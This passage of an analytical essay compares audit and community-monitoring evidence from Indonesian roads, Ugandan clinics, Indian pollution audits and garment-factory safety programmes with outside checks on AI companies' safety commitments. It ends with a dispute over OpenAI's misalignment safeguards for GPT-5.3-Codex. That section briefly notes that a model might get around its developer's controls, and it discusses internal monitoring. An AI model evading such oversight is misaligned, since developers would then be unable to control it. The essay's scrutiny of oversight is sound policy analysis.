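| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Only the audits made a clear difference. The reduction for the road alone just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt, which makes the result more impressive.

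The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledgers improperly and 17% lacked receipts. Such findings are embarrassing but rarely prove theft. Olken compared them with the engineers' figures and found that villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing. The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relationship with the missing money.

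Some officials also turned to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors didn't examine. The project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages.

The invitations added about 15 people to meetings that usually drew fewer than 50, and nearly all of the extra people were ordinary villagers. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the calculation method, but missing materials did not fall. Since materials made up more than two thirds of road spending and unskilled labour only a fifth, the total amount missing hardly changed.

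The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schoolchildren took them home. The reduction was roughly five to nine percentage points, though it was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable. The heads had probably given the forms to people who liked the project.

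Olken's averages may also understate what villagers can do by themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect where an audit was due. They argue that people who trust the auditors leave the monitoring to them.

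### Why villagers noticed prices but not quantities

While the roads were under construction, Olken's team also asked 3,691 adults how likely they thought corruption in the project was. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compared their answers with the engineers' figures for missing spending. Villagers could distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally, but their suspicions were only weakly related to how much was missing. A rise in missing spending from 24% to 26.4% was associated with a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, from about 36%, in the share of people who suspected any corruption.

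Villagers were more likely to suspect corruption when prices were inflated, but their suspicions were almost unrelated to inflated quantities. They can ask any supplier what a load of gravel costs, but nobody can tell how many loads are in a finished road by walking along it, and even trained engineers have to measure carefully. On average, the teams building the roads reported prices close to market rates, and essentially all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Olken thinks officials may have chosen this method deliberately, and argues that effective monitoring needs specialists who can detect several kinds of theft.

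People in ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption, but the engineers found less money missing there. Olken suggests that villagers who distrust their neighbours go to more monitoring meetings, which reduces theft. A government that sent auditors wherever people complained most would have sent them to some of the less corrupt villages.

Villagers' suspicions were no more accurate about missing wages than about missing gravel, so visibility does not explain why the invitations reduced wage theft. Olken thinks the reason is that villagers had more to gain personally from challenging missing wages. A worker who discovers at a meeting that the team billed for his unpaid labour can demand the money for himself. If he complains about gravel, he gets a slightly better road, which he shares with about 2,500 other adults whether or not they helped. The invitations also had less effect on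 missing wages where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend. Olken calls this evidence speculative, but it matches the split between labour and materials complaints in Andhra Pradesh.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Patients see more of a clinic than villagers see of a road's foundations. They know if the nurse is absent or the drugs have run out, so one might expect them to be better monitors.

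The first Ugandan trial, reported in *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009), covered 50 rural clinics and the communities around them. In half of these communities, local organisations presented villagers with a report card on their clinic, helped them draw up a plan and arranged for them to meet the staff. A year later, these villagers were monitoring their clinics more closely and the staff appeared to be working harder. More people used the clinics, infants weighed more, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison communities.

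Ten years after that programme began, other organisations in Uganda copied it as closely as they could. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) compared 187 clinics that received either the full programme or nothing, and followed 7,288 households. The report cards showed how each clinic compared with its district. About 100 people attended the average community meeting. Villagers and staff then signed a "social contract" listing what each side would do, and the organisers returned every six months to check progress.

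After 20 months, the quality of treatment had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 weak. The clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. But villagers did not monitor their clinics more, use them more or have healthier children, and child mortality did not fall. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on these outcomes. The evidence was less conclusive on whether staff felt more pressure from villagers.

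The slight improvement in care therefore can't have come from villagers watching the staff more closely. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the staff responded directly to the report cards and meetings.

Raffler and colleagues offer several explanations for the villagers' inaction. A villager who learns that her clinic is below the district average can't tell whether the nurses are lazy or the government has failed to send supplies. The nurses will blame the government, which is often plausible in Uganda. Even if she is sure the nurses are at fault, she has no way to punish them. Low awareness may also have contributed, since fewer than 20% of households in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings. They doubt that this was the main reason, because Björkman and Svensson's meetings directly reached only about 6% of households.

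They put more weight on how poor health was at the start, and compare six trials of similar programmes:

| Country and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure | More use of clinics | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
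| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |

(The Indian entry is unclear because Raffler and colleagues credit that trial with reducing child deaths in their introduction, but not in their own comparison.)

The programmes increased clinic use only where many children were dying. Raffler and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own trial, where child mortality fell in the areas that started with the highest rates. Their explanation is reasonable, but six trials in five countries can't rule out others. Björkman and Svensson studied only 50 clinics, so chance may have exaggerated their results.

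Citizen pressure increased only in the first Ugandan trial. In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell without such an increase, perhaps because more sick children went to a clinic. An evaluator who looked only at deaths could easily have credited community monitoring with a success it did not cause.

### Does community monitoring need official power behind it?

The political scientist Jonathan Fox had a different explanation for why some programmes work and others don't. In *Social Accountability* (2015), he reviewed 25 quantitative evaluations and sorted them into two groups, tactical and strategic. In tactical programmes, organisers give people information and hope that they will act on it and that officials will respond. Strategic programmes combine several methods, make it easier for people to act together, and strengthen the government's ability to respond. Fox describes this as joining "voice"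 to "teeth". By teeth he means the state's capacity to respond to citizens, which includes more than punishment. He found mixed results for tactical programmes and much more promising results for strategic ones.

The second Ugandan trial fits his argument. Villagers had information and meetings but no power over clinic staff, and they did not put more pressure on the staff. Where local government officials attended the meetings, the programme's effect on the quality of treatment was nearly twice as large. Some of these officials supervise and can discipline health workers. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have preferred clinics that were already improving. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the trial, concluded that information combined with more oversight can change staff behaviour, though only marginally.

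The first Ugandan trial is harder for Fox to explain. Its organisers also relied on information and meetings and gave villagers no power to punish staff, yet they got the best results of all.

Fox also disputes the usual reading of the Indonesian trial, that government audits worked better than community monitoring. Prosecutions were rare, so he thinks the officials mainly feared what their neighbours would do after hearing the findings. Olken's data give this some support, because the audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Missing spending in those villages fell to an estimated 6%. However, the auditors were due to read out their findings in every audited village, so the trial cannot show whether a confidential audit would have worked as well. The reanalysis by Gonzalez and colleagues also complicates Fox's view, because official audits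 seem to have made the villagers' own monitoring less effective.

Public meetings between citizens and officials may not be enough either. The Ugandan government holds forums called barazas, where officials present information and citizens can challenge them. Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues tested these forums in a randomised trial, reported in *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* (2023). Raffler and colleagues class the effects as weak.

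Aston and Zimmer Santos (2022), in *Social Accountability and Service Delivery Effectiveness*, doubt that punishment matters as much as many scholars assume. They examined 11 earlier reviews and 35 cases, and found a likely link between sanctions and short-term improvements in half the cases, but the improvements almost never lasted. Close to half the cases involved serious harm, such as reprisals against whistle-blowers or conflict between staff and patients. Punishment often fell on people with little power, such as absent nurses and small contractors. Cooperative approaches did slightly better on average, although organisers may have chosen them in places where officials were already willing to help.

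### Roads, clinics and closed software

Most of the promises in an AI company's safety framework resemble the gravel in Olken's roads, which villagers found harder to check than their wages. A user can check that a document was published, just as a villager can check a price, but can't tell from the finished product how many tests the company ran, how hard the testers tried or whether anyone acted on the results. Olken's engineers could dig up the road afterwards. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model that way, and even with a copy of its weights they couldn't tell which tests the company had run.

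The evidence users see is often ambiguous, as it was for the patients in Uganda. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, the company may have skipped a test, or it may have tested carefully and missed the problem. If the company says it tested carefully, the user has no way to disprove it.

Users also have little to gain personally from checking safety claims. Someone whom a company has overcharged will pursue a refund, as the labourer pursues his wages. But when a developer skips a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, it endangers everyone a little, so each user can reasonably leave the checking to somebody else.

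Software is easier to check than roads in one respect. Each village had its own road, so finding a hole in one told people nothing about the next. A company often sells the same model to millions of people, so one skilled tester can find a fault for all of them. The tester may have to work quickly, because the company can change the model overnight.

If AI companies behave like the Javanese road teams, they will keep the promises that outsiders can check and save money on the rest. In that case, a company's good record on publishing documents is weak evidence that it runs its tests properly. The road teams stole less when they knew before they started that an auditor would come, even though the auditors rarely proved anything. Of the American state laws, Illinois's comes closest to giving AI developers the same certainty that they will be audited, because its audits are yearly.

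## Factories: auditors paid by the audited, and monitoring run with workers

The auditors in Olken's trial worked for the Indonesian government, and the villages did not choose them. In much of industry, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose a customer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement distorts audit reports.

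### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's dirtier industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant hired a certified audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the state Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reporting.

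*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

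The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of the findings. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

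Late in the second year, the engineers back-checked plants in both groups. Where plants had chosen their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney. The engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with less than a fifth of the back-check readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, because the plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

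The same pattern held for all the air and water pollutants together:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Implied detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The detection rates are rough calculations from the paper's estimates, on the assumption that every violation the auditors reported was real. The fall of about 80% in false readings is the researchers' own result.

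Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at a 28% reduction. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and her colleagues explain that the board keeps its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely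 dirty plants raised the comparison group's average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they think the high readings were genuine.

Honest reports would probably have changed little if the board had ignored them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The officials named in Andhra Pradesh's social audits faced a much weaker threat of punishment.

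The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some back-checks. If the board assigned auditors but let the price stay below the cost of a proper audit, the auditors would still skip measurements.

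Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence who audited whom. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment, but they leave the fees, and how auditors receive them, to later guidelines. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits that a company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

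Critics quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) worry about the independence of the new agency that will certify auditors, and about enforcement. Almost half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025, so it is unclear who will act on the auditors' reports.

### Which factory auditors report more violations

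Labour conditions are harder to recheck than chimney emissions. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later, but can't tell from a tidy payroll how many hours someone worked last month. Research on factory labour audits therefore mostly compares what different auditors report, without knowing how much they all miss.

The largest such study is by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations of the buyer's code of conduct. Because many suppliers had several audits, the researchers could compare different audits of the same factory:

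| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained auditor | About 2% more |
| The audit was unannounced | No clear difference |

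More experienced teams reported more violations too, though the gain from each extra year diminished. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The payment effect is in the direction one would expect after Gujarat, but it is surprisingly small. This may be partly because buyers do not always want bad news either. A clothing company with an autumn range to deliver gains little from learning that its supplier locks the fire exits. If so, auditors missed a lot whoever paid them, and comparing the two groups would not show it. The auditing company in the study may also have had stricter internal controls than Gujarat's small audit firms.

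An audit that reports more violations may not be a better one. Short and her colleagues point to earlier research in which new government inspectors recorded every violation, while experienced ones let trivial violations pass. The extra violations that some teams reported could be serious, such as locked exits, or trivial, such as missing signatures.

Audit teams also reported fewer violations with each visit, and by the fourth audit they reported 2.8 fewer than at the first. Factories may have fixed the problems, or they may have learned what to hide, much as Afridi and Iversen suspected officials in Andhra Pradesh had done.

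Auditing firms usually let their schedulers choose the team, matching people to factories by language and availability. Few clients asked for anything different, although the firms said clients could. Rotating auditors and training them better would be a cheap improvement, but would not address the deceptions that managers prepare before auditors arrive.

### Certified before the fire: Ali Enterprises

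On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that includes health and safety. Three weeks later the factory burned down, killing more than 250 workers (Zaheer 2012, *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*). The building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Some workers survived by jumping from upper floors.

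KiK, the German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer, says in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that it had an independent company audit the factory four times, until no fire safety problems remained. The last audit was in December 2011. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith.

RINA defended its certificate by saying that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed by the time the fire broke out. But Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that managers put up the fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

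Both accounts could be accurate, since an auditor who saw extinguishers on the wall would have recorded them. But buyers learn very little about other days from an audit that managers can pass by making the factory look safe for one day. The barred windows need a separate explanation. Managers could have fitted the bars in two months, but it seems more likely that the auditors saw them and did not treat them as a reason to refuse the certificate.

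The people who commissioned and carried out the audits were several steps away from the workers. A subcontractor inspected the factory for RINA. The audit standard belonged to Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit that got much of its money from corporations, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.

After the fire, the factory owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a news investigation archived by News Sniffer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fight for justice continues eight years on from garment factory fire* reports the argument that certification had also removed any incentive for the owners or KiK to make the factory safer. That is slightly overstated, because owners who valued their stock had other reasons to prevent fires. But a buyer that held a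 certificate had less reason to ask the workers about conditions in the factory.

### Audits that did not cover the building: Rana Plaza

Seven months later, in April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed about 1,100 garment workers. Auditors had checked at least two of the factories inside against a code of conduct used by European buyers. The audits covered matters such as working hours and fire precautions, but did not include an engineer's assessment of the building's structure.

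By then the workers knew more than the buyers did. Large cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank on a lower floor had told its staff to stay home. The garment workers had seen the cracks too, but their managers ordered them back to their machines.

Auditors certified the Ali Enterprises factory despite a danger that was within their remit. At Rana Plaza, the fatal danger was outside the auditors' remit, so even an honest auditor could have passed the factories. A detection rate calculated from the items on the auditors' checklist would not have accounted for the cracks either. Workers in both buildings knew something that would have helped an inspector, but they had no safe way to report it, and nobody was responsible for acting on it.

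### The Fair Food Program: complaints, interviews and lost sales

The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms in 2011, gives farmworkers such a channel. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, persuaded large food companies to sign legally binding agreements, and 14 companies now take part. They pay a small premium on produce, and most of that premium goes to the workers as a bonus. They must also stop buying from any farm the programme suspends.

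A separate organisation, the Fair Food Standards Council, does the monitoring. According to its *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), investigators interview at least half the workers present at the locations they audit, in the fields, on buses, by phone and in housing camps. They also check payrolls. Time clocks that the workers operate themselves have replaced handwritten timesheets, which supervisors elsewhere have long falsified to hide unpaid hours. Current and former farmworkers teach workers their rights in paid sessions, usually shortly before an audit, and anyone can call a complaint line at any hour.

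In each of their first two seasons, nearly 20% of growers seriously obstructed the audits, and the council often found managers or supervisors coaching or intimidating workers. When it did, it made the farm's management call the workers together, apologise and promise that they could speak freely. After the first two seasons, serious obstruction fell by 85%. These figures leave out any coaching that investigators didn't notice, and a worker who convincingly repeated a rehearsed answer would count as evidence that the farm was behaving well.

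Interviews and complaints make up for each other's weaknesses. A new worker may not trust the complaint line, and a picker can't know if the payroll office has left the premium out of another worker's wages. An investigator who checks the payroll can find that error, but is unlikely to be in the field when a supervisor harasses someone.

Between November 2011 and September 2024, the council received more than 4,000 complaints. It confirmed a violation in 32% of them. In another 31% it could not confirm one, but the farm agreed to address the problem. The council settled 54% of all cases within two weeks, but in 2023–24 the share was below half. Speed matters to migrant workers, who may be in another state by the time an investigation ends.

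The council's records list 55 cases of retaliation over thirteen seasons. One early season had 14, but later seasons had at most one each. After a farm's fourth season, the council found no further retaliation at 91% of farms. At the rest, one or two supervisors were responsible, and no worker lost a job over it. These records are much better evidence than the impressions of Telangana's auditors because they consist of individual, investigated cases.

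It may still leave out the least visible form of retaliation. About two thirds of the workers on these farms now come from abroad on H-2A visas, which tie them to one employer. A worker who isn't invited back the next season may never find out whether a complaint was the reason. The council checks how farms treat visa workers, but it is much harder to prove why a worker wasn't invited back than to prove that a supervisor threatened her.

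The programme rarely uses its main penalty, suspension. It has suspended farms eight times, six of them in the first three seasons and none since 2019, and it has put no farm on probation since 2018. The council believes the threat of losing customers is now enough to keep farms compliant. A sceptic could reply that the council has become friendlier with the growers. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because the same organisation inspects the farms, recommends the penalties and writes the report.

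Some of its numbers do suggest real improvement. Confirmed violations from complaints fell from 204 in 2014–15 to 53 in 2023–24, while the number of farms audited rose from 65 to 81. The council interviewed about a third fewer workers, but that drop is too small to explain the fall in violations. Workers had not given up on complaining either, since they made 284 complaints in the later season, compared with 524 in the earlier one. An outside recheck of a few farms would make the case much stronger.

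The programme has not eliminated serious abuse everywhere it operates. In 2016 workers and investigators uncovered forced labour on a participating farm. The grower had hired a supervisor who was on the programme's list of banned people, without checking the list. The farm was suspended and the culprit went to prison, a stronger result than most of the audits described so far achieved.

Its biggest limitation is its size, at just over 50 farms in 23 states and about 20,000 workers. Farms and produce buyers across the country have resisted joining, according to ProPublica's *Farmworkers Are Frequently Exploited* (2025). Many of the newest members joined after the US Department of Agriculture offered subsidies, which paid farms in the programme more than $15 million. Growers willing to let investigators interview half their workforce may have been better employers to begin with, although few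 met the programme's standards when they joined. Only 21%, for example, handled complaints properly at the start, compared with an average of 84% after six seasons.

### The Bangladesh Accord: inspections that buyers had to act on

After Rana Plaza, many clothing companies signed a legally binding agreement to pay for fire safety and structural repairs in their Bangladeshi suppliers' factories, a commitment they had long avoided. Short and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 200 brands eventually signed the agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, with global and Bangladeshi trade unions.

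The Accord used its own engineers, who did not depend on the factories for business, to inspect about 1,600 buildings for structural, fire and electrical hazards. It published their reports and each factory's progress on repairs, so workers could look up what the engineers had found in their own building. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers could complain about safety without going through their managers.

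By 2019 factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though the repairs took much longer than planned and most factories missed their original deadlines. Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, recovered only a small share of the money its social auditors reported stolen, but installing a missing fire door is easier than recovering stolen money.

The unions could also enforce the agreement against the brands. In 2016 they took two brands to arbitration for failing to get suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both cases were settled, one for $2.3 million. KiK's customers and the workers at Ali Enterprises had no comparable contract to enforce when KiK decided four audits were enough.

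Factory owners complained that they paid for much of the work while brands pressed them for lower prices. Others objected that the Accord covered building safety but not wages or hours, and reached only factories that supplied its members. The Bangladeshi government and the owners' association wanted foreign inspectors to leave, and in 2020 a national body took over the inspections. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so they now help run the body that inspects their factories.

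### What would have to change together

The Gujarat study gives the strongest evidence that changing an auditor's incentives changes the findings, because it alone assigned a new system at random. The farm and garment programmes have no randomly assigned comparison group, but their records are hard to dismiss, particularly those of repairs, because an engineer can check whether a factory has installed a fire door.

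Having someone other than the factory pay auditors seems necessary but is clearly not sufficient. KiK, the buyer, arranged its own audits of Ali Enterprises, and they did not prevent the deaths there. Auditors have a reason to look harder when they are assigned to a factory and someone rechecks their work. This matters for AI because companies currently choose their own outside evaluators.

Back-checks work well for smoke emissions, but a second visitor to a clothing factory may see only the same extinguishers that the first one saw. The best check on a labour inspector is often a worker who can describe what the factory was like the day before the inspection, provided that managers can't overhear her or punish her for talking. The Fair Food Program puts a great deal of effort into meeting these conditions.

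Binding contracts solve a different problem, which is that buyers can ignore audits. A buyer with that freedom can always find a reason to keep a cheap supplier. The Fair Food and Accord buyers had given up that freedom before anyone knew which supplier would fail.

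## Reading AI companies' documents against their promises

Anyone can read an AI company's published documents without a contract or the company's consent, so most outside checks on safety commitments have started with them. Some checkers grade many companies against one list of questions, while others check a single model against a single promise.

### Four scorecards

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out from the companies' published documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*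 (2025).

They broke the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the original wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator and had to support every score with a source and a quotation. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague, and settled the disagreements with their co-authors.

A company earned a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside research did not count. The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) They also did badly on rewarding outside reports of flaws, where they averaged 34% and half scored zero.

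This method counts silence as failure. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments was a promise to tell the public anything. A company with an excellent programme for catching employees who steal weights would score zero if it kept the programme secret, even for good security reasons. So the 17% measures how much companies disclose about their security, and they may be more secure than it suggests. The 34% is more damning, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has to publicise the rewards to get any reports. Silence about them is therefore good evidence that it offers none.

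The scoring could also be generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got the points anyway. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A missing document is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company had promised to publish it. Companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and The Midas Project (2025) checked all sixteen original signatories at the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. One was the French company Mistral, and in July 2026 reviewers were still urging it to publish a full framework. The tracker's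 letter grades are more debatable than this count because they also reflect the group's opinion of how good each policy is.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, but they gave credit for what a company promised in its framework and ignored its system cards, so a company could earn credit for a promise it broke. For example, xAI committed to sharing its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The graders also checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. They found that a framework combining the best existing provision on every point would score 54%, against 34% for the best actual one, which is useful to anyone negotiating with these companies. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the grading, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, as the researchers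 disclose.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from five of the companies. Some indicators concern conduct, such as how models perform on other researchers' safety benchmarks and how a company responds when its product may have hurt someone. Others measure openness, including one that records whether the company answered the survey. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute admits it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

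Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned about catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release model weights, because those companies' customers add their own safeguards. The complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full framework.

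| Scorecard | What it scores | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Disclosure: published evidence of keeping each promise | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Seoul commitments | Disclosure, which is what the companies had promised, and the quality of the policy | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Safety frameworks | Wording of the promises only | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
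| AI Safety Index | Some conduct, but largely disclosure | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

OpenAI scored 83% for its White House commitments, 33% for its safety framework and a C in the index. These results are compatible because a company can publish plenty of evidence about vague promises while making few precise ones. Rankings also depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which looks at practice more widely, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

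A company can raise most of these scores by publishing more, without changing how it tests or guards its models. The added material is still useful because it gives other readers something to check.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that OpenAI has subpoenaed, does much of this closer reading. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

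The allegation against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says in its introduction that this rating activated the associated safeguards. The two sides disagree about which safeguards those were.

The answer depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks from a model rated High for cybersecurity. Criminals might use it to attack on a larger scale. Its cybersecurity capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), might also let it get around OpenAI's own controls. The next column lists the required safeguards, which include protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI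 uses the model on a large scale internally. That column does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written and concludes that OpenAI was required to have those protections and did not. OpenAI applies the condition in the risk column to the safeguards column as well. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy.

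The text supports the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed. An outside analysis from before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and the danger it describes requires both abilities. But OpenAI explained its reading only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards.

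A second table in the framework doesn't settle the matter. In the table's row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model had High capabilities in any tracked category. Read literally, this would cover GPT-5.3-Codex, but also every model that OpenAI had rated High only for biology. OpenAI could answer that the row applies only to models with long-range autonomy, since that is the row's subject.

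Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, someone still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same system card, it reported that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model's autonomy may still have been limited, but OpenAI had no robust threshold for judging whether it was. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

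OpenAI also said that it monitored employees' use of the model, but not in real time, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. So if the safeguards were required, the company's own system card is strong evidence that it did not have them. The remaining doubt is whether its internal use was "large-scale", but it probably was, because the monitoring covered all internal use through OpenAI's standard tools and OpenAI called the monitoring system large-scale.

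That is about as strong a case as a reader can build from published documents, but nobody was obliged to rule on it, and no independent body decides such disputes before a release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

In May 2026 OpenAI adopted a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says in the framework that it estimates risks, where appropriate and practicable, by placing models in tiers from 1 to 3.

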